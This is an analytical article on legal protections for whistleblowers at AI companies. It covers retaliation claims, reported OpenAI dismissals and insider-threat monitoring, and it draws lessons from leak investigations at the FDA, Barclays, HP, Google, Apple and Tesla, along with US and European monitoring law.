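Under Sarbanes-Oxley, courts ask whether the employer's action might discourage a reasonable employee from reporting. The act also covers actions short of dismissal, including threats and harassment. In *Halliburton v. Administrative Review Board* (2014), a federal appeals court upheld a finding of retaliation against an oil-services company that had told an accountant's colleagues that he was behind an SEC inquiry. Some of them then avoided him. A company that tells an AI safety team which of its members it is investigating could do similar damage.

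In California, an employee must show that the employer's action materially affected the terms of employment. In *Francis v. City of Los Angeles* (2022), a series of slights was not enough because they had no such effect, according to Midpage's *Mallon v. Hologic* (2025). An hour's interview that leads to nothing would probably fail that test. Suspending a researcher for six weeks, or taking away the model access she needs for her work, would be much more likely to pass.

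A secret search is harder to challenge on its own, because it cannot discourage an employee who never learns of it and may not change her job. It is more likely to matter later, if her employer dismisses her because of what the search found.

### The January 2026 dismissal

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who was its vice president of product policy. She had opposed the "adult mode" for erotic content in ChatGPT that Sam Altman announced in October 2025, according to TechSpot. The Currency reports that the dismissal followed a leave of absence and that OpenAI told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI denied that the dismissal was connected to the concerns she had raised.

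Her objections would count as protected reports under section 1102.5 only if they concerned a suspected violation of some law, such as one protecting children. Most of the objections she made after the October announcement would fall within 90 days of her dismissal, so if they were protected, OpenAI would have to answer the presumption of retaliation. It has an answer, so the case would depend on the evidence for that answer.

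The order of events would matter most. If the colleague complained before executives knew of her objections, and human resources handled his complaint as it handled others, OpenAI's account would look strong. An employer must take such a complaint seriously, whoever it concerns, and a confirmed finding of discrimination is a legitimate reason to dismiss a manager. If someone asked the colleague to complain after she had opposed the launch, or if OpenAI had only warned other managers over similar findings, her account would look much stronger. Her leave makes the interval between objection and dismissal harder to interpret, because the company may have waited for her to return.

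Sayidali and colleagues write that almost no one can prove her firing was retaliation. This fairly describes what outsiders can know, since none of the evidence that would decide the matter is public. In a California court, though, she would have to prove only that a protected objection contributed to her firing. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons.

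### The October 2026 dismissals

NPR reports that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says the three mishandled sensitive information. They too would have to identify a protected report. Talking to METR, the outside evaluator, probably would not qualify, but warning a manager that OpenAI was breaking its published safety framework could. The three do not describe such a warning in their letter, although they write that staff could raise safety concerns openly. Without a protected report, a claim under the California whistleblower statutes would fail even if the dismissals were unfair.

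If the dismissed employees can point to a protected report, they have some evidence of retaliation. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but the company's statement to Forlini did not connect the dismissals with METR. The two explanations are compatible, since talking carelessly to METR could also break a rule on handling information, but a lawyer would ask why the company's public explanation was vaguer than its private one. The letter also says that conduct OpenAI considered normal "last month" had become grounds for dismissal. OpenAI's records should show whether other employees sent METR similar material, and whether anyone else kept access to an executive's email after it should have ended.

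OpenAI cited a "thorough investigation" in a post on X, according to CBS News. The investigation would help the company if its file shows a specific rule, a specific breach and similar punishments for other people. OpenAI could also point to its treatment of outspoken colleagues. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier*, which popularised a term Wang had coined. If OpenAI wanted to dismiss people for speaking out, it could have chosen from hundreds of others. This is only modest evidence, because a company could tolerate a petition and still resent the employees who worked most closely with outsiders.

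It is not public who ordered the search or why. OpenAI may have been looking for the source of The Information's September article and found other conduct in the process, or it may have started with these three people. A court could also reach a different result for each of them, because Wang's explanation depends on requests to the IT department, Korbak's on the rules for one investigation, and Balesni's on what senior executives had approved.

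### Arbitration

Many of these disputes would never reach a jury because arbitration clauses send them to a private arbitrator, whose ruling usually stays confidential and does not bind later cases. Sayidali and colleagues write that companies use such clauses to keep disputes out of public view. If the early SB 53 claims all go to arbitration, engineers may wait years to learn whether the law covers them.

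Whether an employer can force a retaliation claim into arbitration depends on the statute. Employers cannot force arbitration of section 806 claims, so an Anthropic researcher who reports fraud on investors can insist on a public court now that the company's shares trade on the Nasdaq. Appeals courts have allowed arbitration of claims under the Dodd-Frank Act, the more useful federal law for staff at a private company such as OpenAI. SB 53 does not mention arbitration.

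California's courts impose minimum standards on arbitration. In *Armendariz v. Foundation Health* (2000), the state's supreme court required a neutral arbitrator, a written decision and enough discovery for the employee to make her case. It also required the employer to pay the costs unique to arbitration. The employee may still get less discovery than a court would allow. An arbitrator might refuse Ruth the records of the other 24 engineers, which could be her best evidence. An arbitration clause does not bind the state's Labor Commissioner, who can investigate a retaliation complaint separately.

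### What an employee can win

An employee who wins in California can get her job back, her lost wages and a penalty of up to $10,000, which the employer pays to her. The court can also order the company to pay her legal fees. In Murray's federal case, the first verdict led to awards of $653,300 in back pay, $250,000 for other harm and about $1.77 million in legal fees and costs, according to Miller Nash. The fees and costs were nearly twice what he was to receive himself. UBS had fired him in early 2012, and almost 14 years later he still had no final judgment.

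Equity makes an employee's losses harder to value in AI cases. A researcher who is dismissed before her shares vest may lose far more than her salary, and she may have to prove what shares in a private company would have been worth. Even if she gets her job back, she may not be able to do the same work if the company won't give her access to sensitive models again.

SB 53 allows a judge to issue an order before the trial, which could matter more to a safety researcher than money she receives years later. But under the text published by FindLaw, such an order cannot stop the company from dismissing her for conduct "unrelated to the claim of the retaliation". A company that says it dismissed her for leaking will argue that the leak is unrelated to her claim. The judge would then have to form a view on the central dispute within weeks, before most of the evidence is available.

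The company can also keep searching for misconduct after dismissing her, and what it finds can reduce her award. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), a newspaper learned during an age-discrimination lawsuit that its former employee had copied confidential documents because she feared losing her job. The Supreme Court let her lawsuit continue, but said that an employee in her position should generally not get her job back and that back pay should normally stop on the day the employer discovers the misconduct. The employer must prove that the misconduct was so serious that it would have dismissed her for that alone. Suppose a researcher earning $400,000 a year waits three years for a verdict, and the company finds misconduct that serious in her old logs two months after dismissing her. Her claim for lost salary could fall from $1.2 million to about $67,000.

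## Whistleblowers treated as insider threats

Many large employers run insider threat programmes because they would rather prevent the theft of files than go to court over it. These programmes combine background checks, monitoring, staff training and investigations to find people who might misuse their access. They look for signs that someone is about to take confidential information out of the company, but an employee preparing a report to a regulator often shows the same signs.

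### Insider threat programmes at AI companies

RAND's 2024 report on model weights includes an insider threat programme in the third of its five security levels, the first level meant to stop insiders. RAND recommends background checks for all employees, extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems, and training staff to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. It cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases that led to an employee's conviction for taking data, other people had noticed something worrying before the arrest. The fourth level adds occasional tests of employees' integrity and puts preventing leaks ahead of the organisation's other goals. The third level includes an easy way to report security risks to the company's leaders, but RAND's list of elements for the insider threat programme does not mention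 whistleblowers.

Later guidance still emphasized watching individuals. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind described a dedicated team that continuously checks who has access to a model's systems and how each person uses that access, partly to spot anomalies. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats insiders as one of the two main threats from models a company uses only internally, because a capable model increases the damage a malicious employee can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting their weights from insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

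OpenAI said in October 2023 that it was investing in "insider threat safeguards", according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Recruitment has since grown quickly. Revelio Labs, which collects data on jobs, counted 33 insider-threat roles at Anthropic in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, while OpenAI went from nine to 22 in a year, according to Huxiu's Chinese article *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026). The article adds that OpenAI wanted three years' experience for an insider-risk investigator in early 2024, and now wants eight years and a US security clearance for a senior one. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both hired from US intelligence to counter foreign spies.

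In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers responded by urging AI companies to control employees' access more tightly. But some employees had been warning OpenAI about its security since before it launched ChatGPT in 2022, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026). A security team needs such employees, and they will tell it less if they expect to be investigated by it.

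### Three thieves and 15 whistleblowers

RAND lists "disgruntled employees" among the attackers its third security level should stop. A safety researcher whose managers have ignored her warning fits that description. She may open test reports from projects she doesn't work on, stay late so that nobody asks what she is reading, and write to a lawyer she has never contacted before. An engineer about to sell secrets to a competitor may do the same things.

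Suppose that a company of 3,000 has three thieves and 15 employees who are preparing reports about safety, and that its monitoring system flags 90% of both groups and 1% of everyone else. All these figures are invented. The system will flag

3 × 0.9 + 15 × 0.9 + 2,982 × 0.01 = 2.7 + 13.5 + 29.8 = 46

people. Any one of them has about a 6% chance of being a thief and a 29% chance of being a whistleblower. The table shows what happens if one assumption changes at a time.

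| Assumption changed | Thieves flagged | Whistleblowers flagged | Others flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 13.5 | 29.8 | 46.0 |
| The system flags 0.1% of everyone else | 2.7 | 13.5 | 3.0 | 19.2 |
| Only one employee is preparing a report | 2.7 | 0.9 | 30.0 | 33.6 |
| Careful thieves: the system flags 30% of them | 0.9 | 13.5 | 29.8 | 44.2 |
| Careful whistleblowers: the system flags 30% of them | 2.7 | 4.5 | 29.8 | 37.0 |

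The second row is the most awkward for the company. Cutting false alarms by nine-tenths raises the chance that a flagged employee is a thief to 14%, but 70% of the people flagged are whistleblowers. Better software of this kind stops flagging colleagues who were merely working late, but it doesn't separate thieves from whistleblowers, because both are collecting documents.

The ratio of flagged whistleblowers to flagged thieves depends only on how many of each there are and how often the system detects each group. With 15 whistleblowers and three thieves, the system would have to miss 82% of the whistleblowers to flag equal numbers of both. Professional thieves are also more likely to know what triggers an alert, while an employee who thinks she is acting lawfully may not try to hide what she is doing.

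Fifteen people saving documents is probably too many for an ordinary month, since AIWI's collection has only 30 cases of anonymous disclosure from the whole industry in about a year. Three thieves may also be too many, and nobody knows either number. But after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, a company could easily have 15 people saving documents in case they need them later, and the incident would not create more thieves.

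A flag only starts an inquiry, and a good investigator will clear most of the 46 people flagged. The inquiry does little harm to someone who was just working late, but to clear a whistleblower, the investigator may have to read her draft complaint, and by then the company knows she is the whistleblower.

### The FDA's monitoring of its scientists

The best-documented example is from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Scientists who reviewed medical devices there had complained to Congress and to President-elect Obama's staff that managers were approving unsafe equipment. The *New York Times* then published articles that drew on manufacturers' confidential applications. In April 2010, lawyers for GE Healthcare asked the FDA to investigate a leak about one of its scanners.

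Six days later the FDA secretly installed software on the laptop of Robert Smith, one of the scientists, that recorded his keystrokes and took a screenshot every few seconds. By the end of June the FDA was monitoring four of his colleagues in the same way. It also copied their hard drives, and sometimes the personal memory sticks they plugged into work computers.

The FDA had decent reasons to suspect Smith. The *Times* had quoted him, and an earlier audit had identified him as the only person who opened certain leaked files without a valid reason, according to the *Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Computer Monitoring of Certain Employees* (2014) by the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the FDA's parent department, HHS. The law made the search harder to limit. One of the statutes that forbid FDA staff to reveal manufacturers' trade secrets allows disclosure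 to Congress but not to newspapers, so the same laptop could hold both an illegal leak and a protected report.

Contractors searched the software's screenshots for terms such as "colonography" and drew up a list of people connected with the disclosures, including a member of Congress and congressional staff. The FDA also captured messages to the scientists' lawyers and drafts of their whistleblower complaints, according to *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA* (2014), a report by the staffs of the House Oversight Committee and Senator Chuck Grassley. The software picked up messages to Congress because it picked up everything, and the inspector general found no evidence that anyone had set it to target them.

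The oversight bodies disagreed about how bad the surveillance was. The House Oversight Committee report called it unlawful where it covered communications with Congress and the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblowers' complaints. The report also said the FDA never found out who had leaked to the newspapers. AP's *Republicans blast FDA monitoring of whistleblowers* (2014) reports that House Democrats defended the monitoring and cited the inspector general. The inspector general had found the FDA's concern about leaks reasonable and declined to prejudge a lawsuit over whether the monitoring was legal, but he criticised the agency for starting without a monitoring policy or legal advice.

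The FDA concluded from the monitoring that an employee had emailed companies' confidential information to outsiders, and it wrote to the companies to apologise. It let the appointments of two of the five scientists lapse, terminated a third, and gave a fourth notice of removal but later reappointed her temporarily, while the fifth stayed.

The surveillance then caused a far larger leak in May 2012, when a contractor printing the records put about 80,000 pages of them on a public website for six days. The pages included the scientists' correspondence with Congress and their lawyers.

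### Executive Order 13587 and the FBI

In October 2011, the year after WikiLeaks began publishing secret US diplomatic cables, President Obama told every agency that uses classified computer networks to set up an insider threat programme. *Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011) tries to protect whistleblowers by stating that the programmes "shall not seek to deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that whistleblower laws protect.

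The word "seek" weakens the rule by making it about purpose. A programme could read every whistleblower's email while looking for spies and still comply. According to the inspector general, the FDA had not been seeking protected messages either. The order also states that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court.

Grassley asked for the FBI's training materials to see how it taught staff to tell whistleblowers from insider threats. The bureau offered a briefing instead. Grassley told the Senate in *Whistleblower Protections* (2014) that the head of the FBI's programme had said there was no need to worry, because whistleblowers had to "register" and the programme could then avoid them. The FBI officials walked out after ten minutes. A spokesman later said that the bureau had no plans to register whistleblowers and that there had been a misunderstanding about the nature of the briefing,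 according to *Intelligence security initiatives have chilling effect on federal whistleblowers, critics say*.

Registering whistleblowers has a practical purpose, since a monitoring system can't exempt them unless someone has entered their identities. But if the security team keeps the register, it has a list of the people who most need to stay anonymous.

FBI training slides from 2014 classify leaks, including those to the media, as a type of insider threat. Techdirt's *FBI Insider Threat Program Documents Show How Little It Takes* criticised such programmes for teaching staff to treat normal behaviour as suspicious. Classifying leaks this way is easier to defend at the FBI, whose employees are not covered by the Whistleblower Protection Act, than at an AI company whose staff have a legal right to report some of the same information to a regulator.

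Eddington (2018), a critic of government surveillance, wrote in *Whistleblowers* that newly released documents showed intelligence agencies monitoring would-be whistleblowers' communications, including those with congressional committees.

### The chief executive of Barclays

A company can also deliberately use its security team against a whistleblower. In June 2016 the board of Barclays, a British bank, received an anonymous letter about a recently hired senior employee. The writer, who claimed to be a shareholder, questioned how the chief executive, James Staley, had dealt with concerns about the man at a previous employer. A second letter, apparently from employees, made similar complaints.

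Staley thought the first letter was malicious and asked Group Security, the bank's security department, to find its author. The next day, senior colleagues advised him to stop, and he did. On 8 July the compliance department told him that the complaints about the hiring process seemed unfounded, and he wrongly took this to mean the letter no longer counted as a whistleblower's report. He then told Group Security that he had clearance to resume. Its American contacts found out when and where someone had bought the postage and what it cost. Group Security tried to get video of the purchase but failed, and never identified the writer.

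The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that Staley had a conflict of interest, because the letter was partly about him, and that he should have left the investigation to compliance. It fined him £321,200 (FCA, *Final Notice*, 2018), and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined him another £321,230 (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2018). The fines totalled £642,430, about 14% of a year's pay, and Staley kept his job.

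The two regulators fined Barclays' chief executive for a failure of care, and neither had to show that he meant to punish anyone. The case is useful for AI companies because Barclays already had a specialist whistleblowing team with a sensible policy, and he bypassed both by telling the security department that he had permission.

### Separate teams and legal review

The obvious fix is to have the whistleblowing team tell the security department about that permission directly, in writing. An AI company could go further and have a small team outside security make the first check of everyone the system flags. At two hours each, checking the 46 people in the example would take 92 hours, and a company that pays investigators up to $500,000 a year can afford to pay for that.

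A thief can finish copying files while two departments arrange a meeting, but the security team can block a transfer within seconds without knowing why it started. The other team can then read the files and talk to the employee. Blocking the transfer is hard on a whistleblower, who loses access to her evidence and learns that someone is watching, so the company should at least preserve a copy of what she was looking at.

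The FDA consulted its lawyers only after the monitoring had begun, and legal review before the search would have helped. The agency's 2013 policy requires legal advice, approval from a senior official, and a written statement of the reasons for the monitoring and its limits. Delay is again the main worry, and a company can address it by allowing an emergency search if a lawyer reviews it within a day or two. The FDA's monitoring lasted almost 18 months, so a short wait at the start would hardly have mattered.

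A harder problem is that the company's lawyers and executives may approve the monitoring. The director of the FDA's device centre approved the monitoring of scientists who were accusing the centre's managers. The House Oversight Committee concluded in its report that approval by senior officials was not enough, and called for limits on what they could approve. At a minimum, an AI company should bar anyone criticised in a whistleblower's report from ordering or approving a search for its author. If the report is about the chief executive, a director independent of management would have to decide.

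### Excluded communications

A company could bar its investigators from reading employees' messages with regulators, legislators or their own lawyers. House Oversight Committee staff wanted the FDA to filter out such messages and not keep or share them.

A spy who knew about the exclusion could send stolen files to an address that looks like a law firm's. This objection is weak for model weights, because software can block a transfer that large without showing anyone the contents.

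The objection is much stronger for training methods, because an important method can fit into a short email. A reasonable compromise is to send alerts about these addresses to an outside lawyer, who reads the message and tells the company only whether it contains a secret the sender had no right to disclose. Some thefts would still get through. The company would also have to give up software that photographs the whole screen every few seconds, because it collects the protected messages before anyone can filter them.

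### Confidentiality duties

Even a careful investigator will sometimes discover a whistleblower by accident. Grassley proposed keeping whistleblowers' communications separate and letting only certain staff see them, so that a report does not reach the official it accuses. An AI company could require the same in its investigators' contracts and dismiss anyone who violates the requirement.

The investigator's duty of confidentiality need only cover the whistleblower's report, so managers could still learn enough to discipline a thief. An investigator could tell human resources that an engineer copied 4,000 files to a private account, and leave out that he also wrote to the attorney general.

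The company benefits too. If the engineer sues for retaliation, it can show that the managers who dismissed him did not know about the report. This defence works only if the report was kept from them, and at a small company an unexplained visit from the investigators may be enough for colleagues to guess that there was one.

### Audit

After the Staley affair, Barclays had to tell its regulators every year until the end of 2020 about any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower, according to the Bank of England. The senior people responsible for whistleblowing also had to vouch personally for the bank's systems. An executive who knows that a regulator will read about such a search has a good reason to ask for advice before starting one.

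An auditor could review an AI company's searches of its staff without seeing the detection rules, which the company could fairly want to keep secret because they show how it catches spies. The auditor could check how many people the company searched, how many of them had made a report, how many later lost their jobs, and who asked for each search and why. If the company searched 2% of its staff but 40% of those who had raised safety concerns, the auditor should ask for an explanation. The difference could have an innocent cause, because people who raise concerns also tend to open a lot of files.

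An audit cannot protect a whistleblower whom the company has already identified. It also depends on complete records, and Barclays' board did not learn of Staley's search until early 2017, months after it ended. SB 53 does not require AI companies to report attempts to identify anonymous whistleblowers, so for now this kind of audit would be voluntary for a frontier developer in California.

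## Earlier leak hunts at technology companies and the limits the law set

Technology companies hunted for leakers long before frontier AI developers hired insider-threat investigators. Courts and regulators have examined several of these hunts. They acted against companies that tricked outsiders into handing over records, and against confidentiality rules so broad that staff could not safely discuss their pay. They seldom objected when a company searched its own systems and dismissed the person it identified as the leaker.

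### Hewlett-Packard and Microsoft

In 2005 and 2006 the computer maker Hewlett-Packard (HP) tried to find out which director was leaking the board's private discussions to reporters. It hired a security consultancy, which hired a Florida detective agency, which hired Bryan Wagner. The investigators got call records from phone companies by posing as the customers, a trick called pretexting. Their targets included directors, employees, reporters and members of their families, according to CRN's *HP Settles California 'Pretexting' Charges, Pays $14.5 Million*.

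HP identified a leaker, the director George Keyworth. But another director resigned in protest at the investigation, and the chairwoman, Patricia Dunn, lost her post over the scandal in September 2006. California's attorney general sued HP for obtaining the records by fraud, and the company settled that December without a court finding it liable. The settlement was for $14.5 million, of which $13.5 million went to a state fund for prosecuting privacy crimes, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *HP to pay $14.5 million settlement in 'pretexting' scandal* (2006).

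A state judge dismissed the criminal charges against Dunn in March 2007, according to ABC News' *FTC Halts Pretexting Operation Connected to Hewlett-Packard*. The Justice Department (2012) announced that Wagner got three months in prison and the two men from the detective agency got probation. Wagner, who was the furthest removed from HP's board, received the harshest punishment. HP had a respectable reason for its search, since a board can't work well if a director leaks its discussions, but that was no defence to fraud. Congress soon made it a specific federal crime to obtain phone records this way.

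In 2012 a French blogger obtained unreleased Windows code from someone inside Microsoft. He used Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, so the company's investigators could read his messages on its own servers without tricking anyone. They found emails from Alex Kibkalo, a Microsoft employee in Lebanon, who later pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets and got three months in prison.

The search was apparently lawful. Microsoft's terms of service allowed it to look at a user's information to protect its "rights or property", according to *Microsoft stops probing Hotmail to plug leaks* (2014), and the federal law on stored messages exempts the company that provides the service. When the search became public in March 2014, Microsoft first promised that two legal teams independent of the investigation would review any future search, according to Transcend's *Microsoft Tightens Privacy Policy after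 Admitting to Reading Journalist's Emails* (2014). Privacy campaigners were not satisfied, and about a week later Microsoft said it would refer such cases to law enforcement instead of inspecting customers' private content itself.

Bad publicity did what the law had not done, but only for customers. Microsoft's promise did not cover its employees' work email.

### The right to act together

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. They can compare salaries, sign a joint letter about working hours or protest against a colleague's dismissal. Unlike most whistleblower statutes, section 7 can protect them when they talk to a newspaper. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) can order an employer to reinstate a dismissed worker with back pay, but it cannot fine the company.

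The act excludes supervisors, managers, independent contractors and government employees. A highly paid researcher who manages nobody is usually covered, but a team leader who can discipline staff or assign their work using her own judgement usually isn't. Ryan Beiermeister, whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, was a vice president and would almost certainly have been excluded. The act also doesn't protect someone who complains alone and only on her own behalf, because she isn't acting together with other employees.

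Section 7 seldom protects complaints about a product's safety, because it concerns employees' own interests at work. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the board ruled against nursing-home employees who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, reasoning that they were worried about the residents and not about their own conditions. Even a complaint that connects the product with working conditions can lose protection. Workers at a Minnesota sandwich chain put up posters suggesting that customers might get ill because staff could not afford to stay at home when sick. The board sided with the workers, but in *MikLin v. NLRB* (2017) a federal appeals court held that the posters were a disloyal attack on the product.

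Section 7 would therefore probably not protect five AI researchers who jointly tell a newspaper that a model could help someone make a weapon. It should protect them if they jointly ask their employer to drop a non-disparagement clause, because the clause is a term of their employment. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter contained both warnings about AI and demands about equity and retaliation, and the demands fit section 7 much better than the warnings.

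### Apple's warnings to leakers

Apple caught 29 leakers in 2017, according to an internal memo that leaked the next year. In September 2021, after reporters learned what chief executive Tim Cook had told a staff meeting, he wrote to employees that "people who leak confidential information do not belong here". The meeting had covered pay equity as well as company business, so his warning could discourage conversations protected by section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act as well as leaks about products.

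Apple had been investigating the leak of the meeting, and the following month it dismissed Janneke Parrish, a leader of the employee movement #AppleToo, reportedly for deleting material from her work devices. She said the material was personal. The labour board's prosecutors later accused Apple of breaking the law through Cook's email, its confidentiality rules, its surveillance of staff and Parrish's dismissal. They withdrew those allegations in September 2025, and nobody ruled on whether the email was lawful. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the prosecutors said they had reconsidered the allegations after a careful investigation. Engadget's *US labor board drops allegation that Apple's CEO violated employees' rights* (2025) relays Bloomberg's view that the withdrawal was one example of the board becoming friendlier to companies under President Trump.

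A separate case brought by Ashley Gjøvik, another dismissed employee, did change Apple's rules. In April 2025 Apple agreed not to enforce its staff confidentiality agreement's definition of "proprietary information" anywhere in the country, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple to Clarify Confidentiality Pacts in Labor Board Deal* (2025). In a new charge in February 2026, Gjøvik alleged that Apple was still enforcing rules it had withdrawn. Both cases left Apple free to look for people who leak product designs.

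### Google's dismissals and Doe v. Google

In November 2019 Google dismissed four employees, some of whom had organised protests against its work for US border authorities. Google said they had breached its data-security policy by searching for and sharing internal documents unrelated to their jobs. A month later it dismissed Kathryn Spiers, an engineer who had made a browser notice reminding colleagues of their right to organise.

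The labour board's prosecutors accused Google in December 2020 of spying on employees and unlawfully dismissing some of them. The case appears to have ended in private settlements without a ruling, which is unfortunate for AI staff because the central question is likely to come up again. Google let employees open a great many documents, then treated opening some of them as misconduct. A company is entitled to forbid employees from browsing files they have permission to open, but it should have trouble explaining why it noticed only activists doing so.

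Google dismissed an employee for breaking its rules on confidential data, and he sued under the name John Doe in 2016. He and others argued that the rules illegally stopped staff from disclosing their wages, working conditions and unlawful conduct by the company. They relied on California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets an employee sue for penalties on the state's behalf. A trial judge threw out most of the claims because federal labour law displaced them, but an appeals court revived them in 2020, according to JD Supra. The trial court, the Superior Court of California, later decided part of the dispute without a trial in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion*.

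Google eventually settled for $27 million. The lawyers received $9 million, and about $17.7 million was left after other costs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Pays California, Workers Largest PAGA-Only Settlement*. The state took three-quarters of that. The remaining $4.4 million was shared among roughly 100,000 employees, or about $44 each. Semafor's *Google reaches $27 million settlement in case that sparked employee activism* notes that Google had already revised the rules in 2017. The new wording was probably more useful to most of the employees than the money. The settlement excluded contractors and temporary staff.

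### Tesla and Martin Tripp

Martin Tripp, a technician at Tesla's battery factory in Nevada, had much less protection because he acted alone and went to the press. In June 2018 he gave Business Insider internal information about waste and delays in producing the Model 3, and about damaged battery cells he feared had ended up in customers' cars. Tesla's investigators identified him, and the company fired and sued him. It accused him of writing software to hack its manufacturing system, stealing trade secrets and making false claims to reporters, according to Insurance Journal (2020). Tripp called himself a whistleblower. A former Tesla security manager later alleged that the company had hacked Tripp's phone and had him followed.

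The court dismissed Tripp's defamation claim against Tesla in September 2020. Two months later, he agreed to pay the company $400,000 to end its case against him, according to *Ex-Worker To Pay $400K To End Tesla 'Saboteur' Feud* (Chiem, 2020). The settlement left the allegations about his phone unresolved.

Of the people in these cases, Tripp is the closest to an AI employee with a safety concern. The damaged batteries could have hurt the public, and his files seemed to support his worry. But section 7 does not normally cover a lone complaint about a product, and the federal immunity for trade secrets does not cover disclosures to journalists. He announced a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission only after Tesla had dismissed him. He would have had a much better case if he had sent it before he was dismissed and had not gone to the newspaper.

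### The labour board's position on confidentiality rules

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) still applies the test from its 2023 *Stericycle* decision. Its prosecutors must show that an employee who depends on her job could reasonably read a rule as forbidding protected activity. The NLRB's *Board Adopts New Standard for Assessing Lawfulness of Work Rules* explains that the rule is then presumed unlawful unless the employer proves that the rule serves a legitimate and substantial interest and that a narrower rule could not serve it.

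A ban on sharing "any non-public information" would probably fail this test because employees would take it to cover their salaries, but a ban on disclosing model weights, source code and customer data would probably pass. Meta dismissed employees in 2025 under a policy that prohibited leaks regardless of intent. Such a policy would be easier to defend if it listed the kinds of information it covered.

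Employers may soon have more freedom. In February 2026 the board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, encouraged its regional offices to be less aggressive about workplace rules, according to Proskauer's *No Harm, No Foul* (2026). In August she said she was asking the board to overturn *Stericycle*, along with *McLaren Macomb*, a ruling that makes it unlawful even to offer employees a severance agreement with overly broad confidentiality terms. She told the regional offices to apply both decisions in the meantime, SHRM reports.

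Republicans have had a 3–1 majority on the board since August, according to Parsons Behle's *A New NLRB Majority and a Long List of Precedents* (2026), which gives them the three votes the board traditionally requires to overturn a precedent. In September the board restored an older, stricter standard for employees who behave abusively during protected activity, as Nutter's *NLRB Reinstates General Motors Standard for Misconduct During Protected Activity* (2026) explains. The board does not appear to have overturned *Stericycle* by early December.

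In April 2026, however, the board unanimously found that the phone retailer Prime Communications had broken the law with severance agreements that restricted criticism and disclosure too broadly (NLRB, 2026). If *Stericycle* is overturned, California's own laws on discussing wages and working conditions will remain in force. Those laws cost Google $27 million, and they protect supervisors too.

### Limits on monitoring

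Two federal laws from the same 1986 act restrict how American employers read messages. One of them, the wiretap law, forbids intercepting a message in transit, but generally allows it if one party has consented. Most employers get this consent through a policy that staff accept when they join. California usually requires everyone in a conversation to consent, so an employee's consent may not cover a friend who writes to her.

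The Stored Communications Act forbids unauthorised access to messages held by a service provider. The provider is exempt, so a company can usually read work email on its own servers, but it can't access an employee's account elsewhere without permission. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness* (2008), a federal judge found that a New York fitness company had broken the law by using a password saved on its computer to read a former employee's Hotmail.

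Messages to a lawyer are not always protected. In *Holmes v. Petrovich* (2011), a California appeals court let an employer use emails that an employee had sent to her lawyer from her work account, because the company had warned staff that it might inspect their email. The court compared this to consulting a lawyer loudly in the employer's conference room with the door open. A whistleblower in San Francisco is therefore safer writing to her lawyer from her own device and account.

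New York requires private employers to tell new staff in writing if they monitor calls, email or internet use, and to get an acknowledgement. A general statement that the company may monitor everything at any time is enough. The penalty is $500 for a first violation and at most $3,000 for later ones, so the law warns employees about monitoring but hardly limits it.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation limits employee monitoring. An employer needs a lawful basis for it, must tell staff about it, and may collect only the data it needs. Consent rarely counts as a lawful basis, because an employee can't easily refuse. In December 2024 the French data-protection authority fined a property company €40,000 for using software that measured inactivity and took regular screenshots of employees' computers. The fine was small because the company was small. The maximum is 4% of worldwide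 turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

*Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) is the leading human-rights case on employee monitoring. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, told his employer he used a messaging account only for work. The company, which had banned personal use, produced 45 pages of his messages, including intimate ones to his fiancée, and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights held by 11 votes to 6 that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy. They should have asked whether the company had told him in advance that it might read his messages, how much it read, what reason it had, whether a less intrusive method would have worked, how serious the consequences were for him, and what safeguards he had.

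The European Court of Human Rights allows some secret monitoring of employees. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), a supermarket hid cameras above its tills for ten days after noticing large losses of stock, then dismissed the cashiers it filmed stealing. The court accepted this because the manager reasonably suspected serious misconduct and the filming was brief and covered only the area around the tills. It said a slight suspicion would not have been enough.

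### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

These cases apply most directly to AI companies where the law judges how a company investigates a leak. In one hypothetical example, a newspaper reports a failed safety test, and the developer suspects one of its testers of the leak. The table shows how the law would probably treat five ways of investigating her at the developer's San Francisco and Dublin offices.

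| Method | San Francisco | Dublin |
|---|---|---|
| Search her work email and Slack messages | Generally lawful | Lawful if the company had told staff and keeps the search narrow |
| Take screenshots while she reads personal email on a work laptop | Uncertain, because her consent may not be enough | Hard to justify without a specific and serious suspicion |
| Log in to her personal email with a saved password | Unlawful | Unlawful |
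| Read her private conversations with the company's own chatbot | Perhaps lawful if its terms and privacy policy allow it | Probably unlawful, because she supplied the data for another purpose |
| Get her phone records by posing as her | A federal crime | Unlawful |

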